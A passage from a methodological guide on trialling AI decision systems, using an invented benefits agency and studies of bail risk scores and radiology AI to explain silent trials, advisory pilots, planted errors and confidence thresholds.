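The panel will also find claimants whom staff wrongly refused. The agency should decide in advance to reopen their claims once the panel has recorded its answers, which helps the claimants and leaves the trial's data intact.

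Finally, the agency reports errors for each group of claimants and each kind of file. Kwong and colleagues reported theirs by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postcode. Their model's sensitivity, the share of obstructed kidneys it caught, was above 90 per cent in every group for which they could calculate it. They write that its specificity, the share of unobstructed kidneys it cleared, was above 50 per cent in every group, but their table gives 48 per cent for left-sided cases. Groups that rarely appear in a trial need to be tested deliberately. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends feeding the system difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal, before it moves to the next stage. The agency could test its system on handwritten letters, files with missing pages and claims involving rare illnesses.

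### Reactions and outcomes that stay hidden

Because caseworkers never see the output, a silent trial cannot show whether they would trust it too much or overrule it when it was right. Either mistake can make the final decisions less accurate than the system alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could see an algorithm's recommendations and override them. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges were less accurate than it was. A silent trial of the same algorithm could have measured its accuracy correctly and still predicted the court's decisions poorly.

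The trial also cannot show what happens when people act on the output. *AI as an intervention* argues that medical AI should be judged, like a treatment, by whether patients do better. It recommends silent trials to see how a model behaves in new conditions, followed by prospective tests of outcomes. Similarly, once benefit claimants and their doctors learn which phrases lead to a grant, they may start using them, and the system will then receive files unlike any in the trial.

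Testing is harder in bail courts, because they can see reoffending only among the defendants whom judges release. Running the system silently does not solve this, because there is no outcome to score when a judge jails someone the system would have released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes this difficulty and a way around it.

Judges notice things that are not in the data, so an evaluator cannot safely fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age and record. If a judge releases a young man because his family has come to court and offered to look after him, and jails another with the same record who is alone, the first man's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the second would have behaved. The assumption would make the jailed group look safer than it is, and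 so make an algorithm that released more of them seem better than it is.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method compares an algorithm with human judges using only observed outcomes. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others with comparable cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, so the evaluator knows how all 900 behaved. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 126 reoffend. The evaluator has the algorithm rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk and removes the riskiest 200, as if the algorithm had jailed them. If 105 of the remaining 700 reoffended, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

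The method can only test policies stricter than the most lenient judge, because nobody knows how the defendants that judge detained would have behaved if released. It also needs that judge to have a large caseload, and it fails if court staff steer certain defendants towards certain judges.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, among other strategies. In one simulation, an algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. They also considered whether judges were pursuing aims that the algorithm ignored, such as preventing violent crime specifically or avoiding racial inequity. Violent crime also fell in their results, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.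 The effects are large, but they come from simulations in which no judge had to act on the algorithm's advice.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new methods from Ben-Michael and colleagues that improve on the rules of thumb evaluators have been using. The researchers also apply these methods to a real criminal-justice setting.

The invented agency mostly avoids the problem because its panel can decide a refused claim from the file as easily as a granted one. But some of the problem may remain if caseworkers ask for a second medical report only when they doubt a claim, because the panel then has less evidence about the claims they granted.

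### How many cases a gate needs

A system that makes no errors in its first 100 claims may still have a true error rate of 3 per cent. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So after n cases without an error, the adopter can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

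| Cases checked, no errors found | True error rate could be as high as | Wrong decisions a year at the invented agency |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 5,000 |
| 100 | about 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | about 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 50 |

The same reasoning applies to subgroups, where numbers are often tiny. The Toronto model caught all six obstructed kidneys among girls in its last test. The 3/n rule is too rough for so few cases, but the exact calculation gives a possible miss rate of 39 per cent. The published interval for the catch rate runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which gives a false impression of certainty.

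Some serious proposals would give AI systems more autonomy after a small number of cases. In *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025) suggest thresholds for AI agents that test and release software. An agent that only makes recommendations must reach 85 per cent accuracy over 30 decisions before it may propose actions for human approval. It then needs 90 per cent agreement with its human approvers over 50 actions before it may act alone within narrow limits. Nearly full autonomy requires a 95 per cent success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments.

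An agent passes the 30-decision gate with 26 right answers. With that score, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70 to 95 per cent (using the 95 per cent Wilson interval, which suits small samples). An agent with 75 per cent accuracy would pass about one time in ten, and one with 90 per cent accuracy would fail about one time in six. The 50-action gate measures agreement, which has weaknesses as evidence, and an agent with no violations in 100 deployments could still have a true violation rate of 3 per cent. Baqar and colleagues tried their scheme on one software service and describe the results as partly simulated, so there is little evidence that the gates work even for software. Software teams can often reverse a bad release within minutes, so a small sample is easier to defend there than in a benefits office.

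### The invented trial

The agency's system gives each answer a confidence score, and the protocol sets in advance the score above which an answer counts as confident. In the trial, the system's answers count as confident on 60 per cent of claims. The panel checks 1,000 of those claims and 2,500 of the others.

| Claims | Share of all claims | Checked | System wrong | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
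| Confident | 60% | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |
| Other | 40% | 2,500 | 425 (17%) | 350 (14%) |
| All, weighted by share | 100% | 3,500 | 8% | 8% |

In the overall error rates, each type of claim has to count in proportion to how common it is. The system's rate is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 17 = 8 per cent, and the staff's is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 14 = 8 per cent. Dividing all the errors by all the checked claims would give 12.7 per cent for the system and 11.1 per cent for staff. Both figures are too high because the panel deliberately checked more of the difficult claims. They also make the system look worse than staff, when the two have the same overall rate.

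The system halves the errors on confident claims but adds errors on the rest, so a manager who saw only the overall rates would conclude that it makes no difference. This is a reason to consider dividing the work by confidence under conditional deployment. The 2 per cent error rate on confident claims is an estimate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. If the agency's gate required the top of that interval to be below 4 per cent, the system would pass on those claims, but with a limit of 3 per cent it would narrowly fail, even though the observed rate is well below the limit.

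On the other claims, the system's error rate is three percentage points higher than that of staff, and a trial of 500 claims would have been too small to show whether the difference was real. For two independent groups of n claims with error rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n). With 500 claims in each group, the margin is 4.5 points, so an observed gap of three points would be consistent with the system being anywhere from 1.5 points better than staff to 7.5 points worse. With 2,500 claims in each group, the margin is 2 points, and the likely range is 1 to 5 points worse.

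When planning a trial, the agency should calculate how many claims it needs for a good chance of detecting such a gap. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance, which requires n claims in each group, where n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)². For rates of 17 and 14 per cent, n is about 2,300.

That formula assumes that the system and the staff handle different claims. In a silent trial they handle the same claims, and only their disagreements affect the comparison, so fewer claims are needed if they tend to make errors on the same ones. For example, if both had got 200 of the 2,500 claims wrong, about 1,300 claims would have been enough. The agency cannot know before the trial how many errors will overlap, so planning for 2,300 claims is safer.

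About 80 of the agency's 200 daily claims fall outside the confident group, so collecting 2,500 of these harder claims takes at least 32 working days. The panel requires more work, because two assessors must read each of 3,500 claims, which makes 7,000 readings before any tie-breaks. But the agency decides about 20,000 of the harder claims a year, so a difference of three percentage points on them means 600 wrong decisions a year.

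## Running an advisory pilot under supervision

The invented agency learned from the silent trial how often the system is wrong. It now needs an advisory pilot on live claims to measure the error rates of staff alone, the system alone, and the two together. If it gave all staff the advice and sent them a questionnaire six months later, it would learn only whether they liked the system.

| What the agency does | What it learns |
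|---|---|
| Shows the advice on a random half of claims and runs the system silently on the rest | The error rates of staff alone, the system alone and the two together |
| Asks some staff to decide before they see the advice | Which mistakes the advice prevents and which it causes |
| Logs every override and every change of mind, with a reason | Whether staff know things that the system does not |
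| Replays advice that it knows is wrong | Whether staff notice |
| Fixes an end date | Whether the results justify going on |

### Advice on a random half of the cases

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to accept a signed promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or to demand cash bail. The county tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses criminal history and age to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. A clerk numbered the cases in sequence, and court staff printed the scores for the judge only if the last digit was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Prosecutors could not see the next number,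 so they could not steer a case into either group.

In the 1,891 cases from the first year, the judge gave a signature bond to 705 of the 948 defendants who had a score and 705 of the 943 who did not. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a slightly updated version of the same data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not change the judge's error rate. They estimated that following the recommendation alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because more people who would have stayed out of trouble would have had to post bail.

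Random assignment also lets the evaluator compare error rates even though some defendants' outcomes stay hidden. Suppose a judge errs by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. The evaluator can observe the first kind of error. In each group, the rate of the second kind is the share of defendants who would have behaved well on a signature bond, minus the share who received one and behaved well. Nobody knows the share who would have behaved well, but it should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group's error rate from the other's.

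The counts that Imai and colleagues published allow a rough calculation of the change in the error rate. Of the defendants without a score, 22.4 per cent received a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 52.4 per cent received one and committed no new crime. With a score, the figures were 21.3 and 53.1 per cent. The change in the error rate is therefore (21.3 − 53.1) − (22.4 − 52.4) = −1.8 percentage points. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a trial of this size could easily have produced that figure even if the score had no effect.

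Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score changed some decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the court could see the score, against 58 per cent when it could not. But 28 per cent of defendants whose scores the court could see committed a new crime, against 27 per cent of the others, and showing the score made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

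Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the score separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in Dane County, and the second is that only about 5 per cent of defendants would have changed their behaviour because of bail. The second does not apply to the invented agency, because a grant or a refusal always changes the claimant's income. The first could apply anywhere, though a silent trial should reveal the problem before a pilot begins. The PSA is also a published formula and far simpler than the agency's system, so the Dane County trial is better evidence about how to run a pilot than about what modern AI can do.

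If the agency randomises claims, caseworkers who see advice on half their claims may apply what they learn from it to the other half, making the two groups look alike. Randomising caseworkers instead would avoid this problem. But caseworkers differ in skill, so each extra claim from the same person adds less information. The agency would need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many claims, where m is the number of claims per caseworker and ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between caseworkers. With 300 claims each and a ρ of only 0.01, that is about four times as many. Randomising claims is the better choice here, provided the agency watches the error rate on unadvised claims. If that rate falls well below the 8 per cent in the earlier studies, staff may be applying what they have learned from the advice.

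### Recording the first judgement and the reasons for changing it

For a subset of the advised claims, the caseworker records her own decision before she sees the recommendation and makes a final decision afterward. The agency can then see which decisions changed. The panel needs to re-decide only those claims, because the rest don't contribute to the difference between the first and final decisions.

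In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used three versions of this idea with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. Some radiologists saw different patients with and without AI predictions. Others read the same patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the AI's predictions. A third group read each X-ray without the AI and then again with it. The last design is the easiest to build into daily work, but a second look might improve an answer even without advice. The agency can check for this by asking some caseworkers to reconsider a claim with no recommendation on the screen. It should also limit the procedure to a subset, since a caseworker who has already committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than she would in ordinary advisory work.

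Most override logs record only the cases in which a person rejects the advice. Automation bias shows up when people accept it, so the agency should log changes toward the advice as well as away from it. In 2026, radiologists in training reassessed mammograms with AI output after their own first reading and gave a reason for every change. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when they changed a classification, the reasons were fairly evenly split between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A caseworker who only feels surer after seeing the advice has no new evidence to show a supervisor, unlike one who spots an overlooked letter.

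The agency's form should therefore have a field for the page of the file, or the fact outside it, that led to the change, which the panel can then check. People are poor at identifying their own motives, so the agency would learn very little from a box marked "professional judgement".

### Why advice often fails to help

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 overall and by 0.27 in decision tasks with a fixed set of options. An adopter who compares advised staff only with unadvised staff will therefore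 often report a success when the AI alone would have done better.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both, by 0.46, when people alone beat the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI alone beat people. In one set of experiments with the same interface, the AI was 73 per cent accurate at two tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, and advice raised this only to 69 per cent, below the AI's score. They classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the advice.

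Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found a similar pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The margins of error on the old and new shortfalls overlap, so it is unclear whether the gap has grown. Only 171 of the new results included the AI working alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes months to appear, so many of the experiments must have tested models that developers have since replaced. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any one office.

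Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that came with explanations. The later finding is exploratory, and the experiments that offered explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even if the finding holds, the invented agency could make little use of it, because its developer cannot supply a genuine explanation.

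The radiology experiment helps explain how accurate advice can change people's judgements without improving them. The AI was an image model from 2019, and it was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The advice helped when the AI's prediction that a disease was absent was confident, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. All participants had studied 50 examples of the AI's output and passed a comprehension test beforehand, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so neither a training session nor an incentive scheme is an obvious solution.

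Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view, and they treated the two as independent evidence when both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a caseworker reads a doctor's letter and thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the claimant qualifies. If the system then recommends a grant because of separate evidence that is three times as likely when a claimant qualifies as when he does not, the odds rise to 9 to 1. But if the recommendation was based on the same letter, the odds stay at 3 to 1.

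Giving advice too little weight is fairly harmless by itself, because the caseworker's view still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can move that view past the right answer, which is how accurate advice makes some decisions worse. Double counting is hard to avoid with an opaque system, because the caseworker can't see which pages led to the recommendation.

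Automation bias can be much stronger than this when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers made up the suggestions, and few products would stay in use if they were wrong this often, so the size of the drop may differ in a real clinic.

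A smaller experiment from 2025 partly confirms the result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience gives full protection, and the very experienced mammogram readers were clearly not fully protected. Still, an agency that plans to hire junior staff for its reviews because it expects the system to do the hard part has good reason to test them first.

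People reject good advice as well as accepting bad advice. Five radiology societies warn about both tendencies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, and most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Warning people to trust the system less will therefore stop them from accepting some bad advice but also make them reject some good advice.

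Time limits make both mistakes more likely. A caseworker who has ten minutes for a forty-page file cannot check the recommendation against the evidence, so she has to accept it or override it on a hunch. The radiologists had no time limit, and they took about 4 per cent longer with AI than without it. If the agency expects advice to save money by shortening each review, the pilot must run at the caseload planned for permanent use. Otherwise it will measure the work of careful reviewers whose jobs the agency will later cut to make those savings.

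### Agreement rates and planted errors

Managers often watch the agreement rate during a pilot because the software records it automatically. If the system is wrong on a share e of claims, and staff accept a share a of its correct recommendations and a share w of its wrong ones, the agreement rate is (1 − e)a + ew. When e is small, w hardly affects the agreement rate, even though w indicates whether reviewers are protecting people from the system's errors.

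Suppose two offices use a system that is wrong on 2 per cent of claims, and staff in both accept 99 per cent of its correct recommendations. In the first office, staff catch four out of five wrong recommendations, so they agree with the system on 97.4 per cent of claims. In the second, they catch one in twenty and agree on 98.9 per cent. A manager would have trouble distinguishing the offices by their agreement rates, and if she saw agreement as a sign of quality, she would prefer the second.

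The agency can measure w directly with planted errors. It gives staff some files on which it knows the recommendation is wrong and counts how many they catch. It can use the 20 wrong answers the panel found among the 1,000 confident claims it checked in the silent trial. These are better than invented errors, which are likely to be more obvious. The claims are already closed, so the software can discard the caseworkers' decisions and no claimant will be harmed.

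The agency shows each of the 20 files, with its wrong recommendation, to ten caseworkers who have never seen it. They accept the wrong answer in 140 of the 200 readings, but they might have made some of those mistakes without the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. On a claim with only two possible answers, that measure would include mistakes the caseworker would have made alone, because every mistake matches the wrong suggestion. The agency therefore gives the same files to ten other caseworkers without advice. They make 50 mistakes, so the advice accounts for the other 90.

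Staff should know that planted files exist, though not which ones they are. Otherwise the first person to discover one will feel tricked and tell everyone else. The files should also be rare. If a third of recommendations were wrong, as in the later part of the mammogram experiment, caseworkers would soon become warier than they would be in normal work. In a pilot with 12,500 advised claims, 200 planted readings come to less than 2 per cent. Because there are only 20 different files, one or two unusual ones could noticeably shift the result, so the agency should add more as its panel finds more errors.

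### Starting small and stopping on time

The pilot can begin with a few claims a day. Recidiviz, the prison-software nonprofit, limits its tool for summarising meetings to 20 meetings a week in the first phase, 50 in the second and 200 in the third. Inagaki writes that the organisation's reviewers read every output in the first two phases and about a tenth in the third, including every flagged output. Those reviewers check the software, not the officers who use it, so an agency that copied the scheme would still need planted errors to test its staff.

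A short pilot can give a misleading result because people's use of advice changes over time. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced risk scores for defendants overnight. Release without a cash payment rose by 6.5 per cent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. A six-week pilot would have recorded both effects but missed their disappearance. The invented agency should run its pilot for at least six months and report the results month by month, to see whether staff are using the advice less or checking it less.

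The pilot needs a rule for what happens after its end date. Dane County stopped randomising in December 2019. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 the county would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody. The final report, which found no benefit, came out four years later. The score did no measurable harm in that time, but the county could not have known this when it made the change. For the invented agency, the safer rule is to remove the advice from caseworkers' screens on the end date and restore it only after a named official has read the results and approved this.

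### The invented pilot's results

The agency runs its pilot for six months on 25,000 claims and shows staff the system's advice on half of them. From each half, the panel re-decides 2,000 claims on which the system was confident and 2,000 on which it was not. Staff without advice and the system alone have the same error rates as in the silent trial. The two middle rows of the table are estimates from the claims on which staff recorded their own decision before seeing the advice.

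| Per 1,000 claims | Confident claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone: wrong | 40 | 140 |
| Mistakes that the advice prevents | 19 | 15 |
| Mistakes that the advice causes | 9 | 20 |
| Staff with advice: wrong | 30 | 145 |
| System alone: wrong | 20 | 170 |
| Agreement rate | 97.8% | 88.5% |

With advice, staff make mistakes on 3 per cent of the confident claims and 14.5 per cent of the others. Confident claims make up 60 per cent of the total, so the overall error rate is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 14.5 = 7.6 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for staff alone and for the system alone. Over a year, the agency would make 3,800 mistakes instead of 4,000.

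Overall, staff with advice do better than either staff or the system alone, but the results differ by type of claim. On claims where the system is confident, advice helps staff, but they still do worse than the system would alone. They overturn 22 recommendations in every 1,000, and 16 of those are correct. On the other claims, staff do slightly worse with advice than without it. The AI similarly helped the radiologists when it was confident and misled them when it was not.

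None of these differences is firmly established. The overall improvement is 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so the advice could be doing anything from preventing 750 mistakes a year to causing 350. The panel would have to re-decide about 70,000 claims in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small, and the two halves together would take in almost three years of the agency's work. The pilot can still rule out a large benefit and a large harm, which is useful to an agency whose developer has promised to halve its errors.

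The agency could stay in advisory mode and show the advice only on the confident claims. The expected error rate would then be 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 14 = 7.4 per cent, or 3,700 mistakes a year. It is uncertain whether withholding the advice on the harder claims would prevent 100 mistakes, but there is no evidence that showing it there helps. In their 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Dane County score. They estimated that the best policy would show it to the judge only in the few cases where several risk scores were high, and that even this would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point. They also tested a language model, Llama 3, on the same facts about each defendant. Like the score, it recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge imposed it. Llama 3 is well behind current models, so this last result is weak evidence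 about what a court could buy today.

### When a human check is worth having

Advisory mode is justified when reviewers have information that the system lacks, enough time to use it and a demonstrated ability to catch the system's errors. The strongest evidence for the first condition comes from the radiology experiment, where giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw, brought their estimates about 4 per cent closer to the specialists' view. A caseworker has a similar advantage if she can phone a claimant's doctor and learn that the claimant has relapsed since the last letter reported an improvement. The system cannot make that call, so it would miss the relapse however accurately it read the written file.

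The pilot's records can test all three conditions. If staff often justify successful overrides with facts from outside the file, they are adding information. If the time log shows that they open the medical evidence before they decide, they have at least a chance to use it. The planted files show whether they catch errors.

Advisory mode looks safe but isn't when a reviewer reads the same file as the system in a fraction of the time it used to take. She signs the decision and may correct some of the system's mistakes, but she also overrides some correct recommendations, and she may take the blame for a wrong one she had no way to check. The invented agency is close to this position on claims where the system is confident. Its staff accept 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations in the planted files, so their approval does little to protect a claimant whom the system has wrongly refused.

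The law may still require a human decision, whatever the figures show. In that case the fair comparison is between staff with advice and staff without it. In experiments, people usually decide better with advice, though the bail trial found no benefit. Under such a law, the invented agency would be paying for a system, a panel and a permanent supply of planted errors to prevent perhaps 200 or 300 mistakes a year. Long use might also erode its caseworkers' ability to decide without help. The agency might prevent more mistakes by spending the same money on a second caseworker to read the hardest claims, and it could test that in the same way, on a random half of them.

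## Letting the system decide under conditions

On claims where the system is confident, the invented agency's staff get 3 per cent wrong even with the system's advice, while the system alone gets 2 per cent wrong. Conditional deployment would let the system decide those claims and leave the rest to staff. The agency can restrict the types of case the system decides, require a minimum confidence score, have people check a sample of decisions afterwards, and approve the system only until a set date, with extensions only if new evidence supports them. These conditions protect against different failures, so most adopters will need several of them.

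### Limits on the type of case

Limiting which cases the system may decide keeps it away from people it hasn't been tested on and from decisions where a mistake would do too much harm. Permits for driverless cars similarly limit the roads and weather in which the cars may drive. A well-known medical example is IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. Primary-care offices can use it without needing a doctor to interpret the images.

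*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises the pivotal trial, in which Abràmoff and colleagues screened 900 patients. The system detected the disease in 87.2 per cent of patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7 per cent of those who did not. It could not grade the images of about 4 per cent of patients. The trial led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise IDx-DR in 2018, making it the first diagnostic AI of this kind allowed to work without a clinician's interpretation.

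The FDA's permission covered only adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded pregnant women because the disease can progress quickly in pregnancy. Follow-up care further limits the harm from errors. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, who examines the eye before treating it. Only a negative result takes effect without a specialist, and the patient is then screened again in a year.

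Suppose a practice screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the system would miss about 13 of the 100 and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist. For patients who already see a specialist every year, this could be worse than their current care. But many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, and for them the alternative is no screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also summarises a later randomised trial among young people with diabetes, in which an autonomous system raised the share who completed screening to 100 per cent.

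A limit on which cases the AI may decide fails if excluded cases still reach the system. If the invented agency excluded terminally ill claimants but identified them by a tick box on the form, the system would still decide the claims of those who overlooked the box. Managers facing a backlog may also widen the limit to claims on which nobody has tested the system. Even if the limit holds, the claims within it can change, for example when doctors start using a new report form.

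### Limits on confidence

Under a confidence limit, the system decides a case only if its confidence score is above a threshold, and a person decides the rest. If the system decides a share c of cases (its coverage) with error rate e, and staff have error rate h on the rest, the total error rate is c·e + (1 − c)·h. For the invented agency this is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 14 = 6.8 per cent, or 3,400 mistakes a year. There would be 4,000 with either staff alone or the system alone, and about 3,700 with the best advisory arrangement from the pilot.

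The entire reduction of 600 mistakes comes from claims the system is confident about, because staff decide the others in both arrangements. The silent trial checked 1,000 of these confident claims, so the estimate of 600 has a margin of error of about 450. The reduction is probably real, but it could be as small as 150.

A lower threshold would raise coverage by giving the system harder claims. Suppose it added another tenth of all claims, on which the system is wrong 8 per cent of the time and staff 10 per cent. The total error rate would fall to 6.6 per cent, which means 100 fewer mistakes a year. Yet the system's error rate on its own claims would rise from 2 to 2.9 per cent because the added claims are harder, and the staff's would rise from 14 to 15.3 per cent because they would lose some of their easier claims. A manager who looked only at those two rates would reverse a change that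 reduced mistakes. The agency should instead compare how often the system and the staff are wrong on the claims that would move from staff to the system.

A cautious threshold can greatly reduce the share of cases the system decides. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams with artificial intelligence?* simulated a service in which radiologists read only the mammograms that scored above a threshold. One threshold would have cut their reading by 47 per cent but left 7 per cent of the mammograms with cancer unread. A stricter one would have left only 1 per cent of them unread but cut reading by just 17 per cent.

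The agency must also decide whether the system may refuse claims. If half of its confident answers are grants, and its error rates are the same for grants and refusals, allowing it only to grant claims would cut coverage to 30 per cent. Staff would decide the other confident claims at their usual error rate of 4 per cent, and the overall error rate would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 14 = 7.4 per cent. The agency would make 300 more mistakes a year than under the 6.8 per cent arrangement, but a person would read the file before any claim was refused.

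### Checking the scores on local cases

A model's confidence score can be wrong, just as its other outputs can. A score of 95 per cent does not guarantee that the system is right 95 times in 100, and a score that was reliable where the developer tested it may be unreliable elsewhere. Coverage, the share of cases the system can handle without a human, also varies between places. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviewed systems that sort chest X-rays without a radiologist and found that coverage ranged from 15.0 to 99.8 per cent between studies, mainly because some studies used an ordinary screening population and others used a group with a higher risk of disease. An adopter that based its staffing plan on a developer's coverage figure could therefore have far too few staff.

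To check the scores, the invented agency can sort the claims from its silent trial into bands by confidence score and use the panel's decisions to calculate the error rate in each band. It should then repeat this for different groups of claimants and kinds of file. Suppose one in twenty high-confidence claims includes handwritten evidence, and the system gets 15 per cent of those wrong and about 1.3 per cent of the others. Its error rate across all high-confidence claims is still 2 per cent, but the agency would want to send the handwritten files to staff, whatever their scores.

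A software update can change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of one commercial product. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1 per cent. The newer version may well be better, but an adopter that kept its old threshold would be applying an untested rule. The agency should run a new silent trial before it lets an updated version decide anything.

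### When staff receive only the hard cases

The 6.8 per cent estimate assumes that staff will still get 14 per cent of the harder claims wrong once those are the only claims they see. If that rate rose to 15.5 per cent, the agency would do no better than with advice on the confident claims alone. At 17 per cent, the overall error rate would be back at 8 per cent.

If the system decides the easy cases, people's error rate on the difficult ones could rise or fall. Easy cases give people a rest and remind them what an ordinary file looks like. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's breast-screening programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. A radiologist who saw only the doubtful ones would probably find the job more tiring. But caseworkers who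 no longer handled routine claims could spend longer on each difficult one and might decide it better.

That depends on how many caseworkers the agency keeps. Suppose staff spend an hour on a claim the system can decide confidently and two and a half hours on a harder one. The system would handle 60 per cent of the claims but only 37.5 per cent of the work. If the agency cut its staff by 60 per cent to match the system's share of claims, each remaining caseworker would have 56 per cent more work than before, all of it difficult. Their error rate would probably rise above 14 per cent.

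The panel should therefore keep re-deciding a sample of the claims that staff decide, as well as those the system decides. To have a good chance of noticing a rise from 14 to 17 per cent, it would need about 2,300 claims from before the change and as many from after it. The agency should start collecting them straight away and postpone any job cuts until it has the result.

### The Swedish mammography trial

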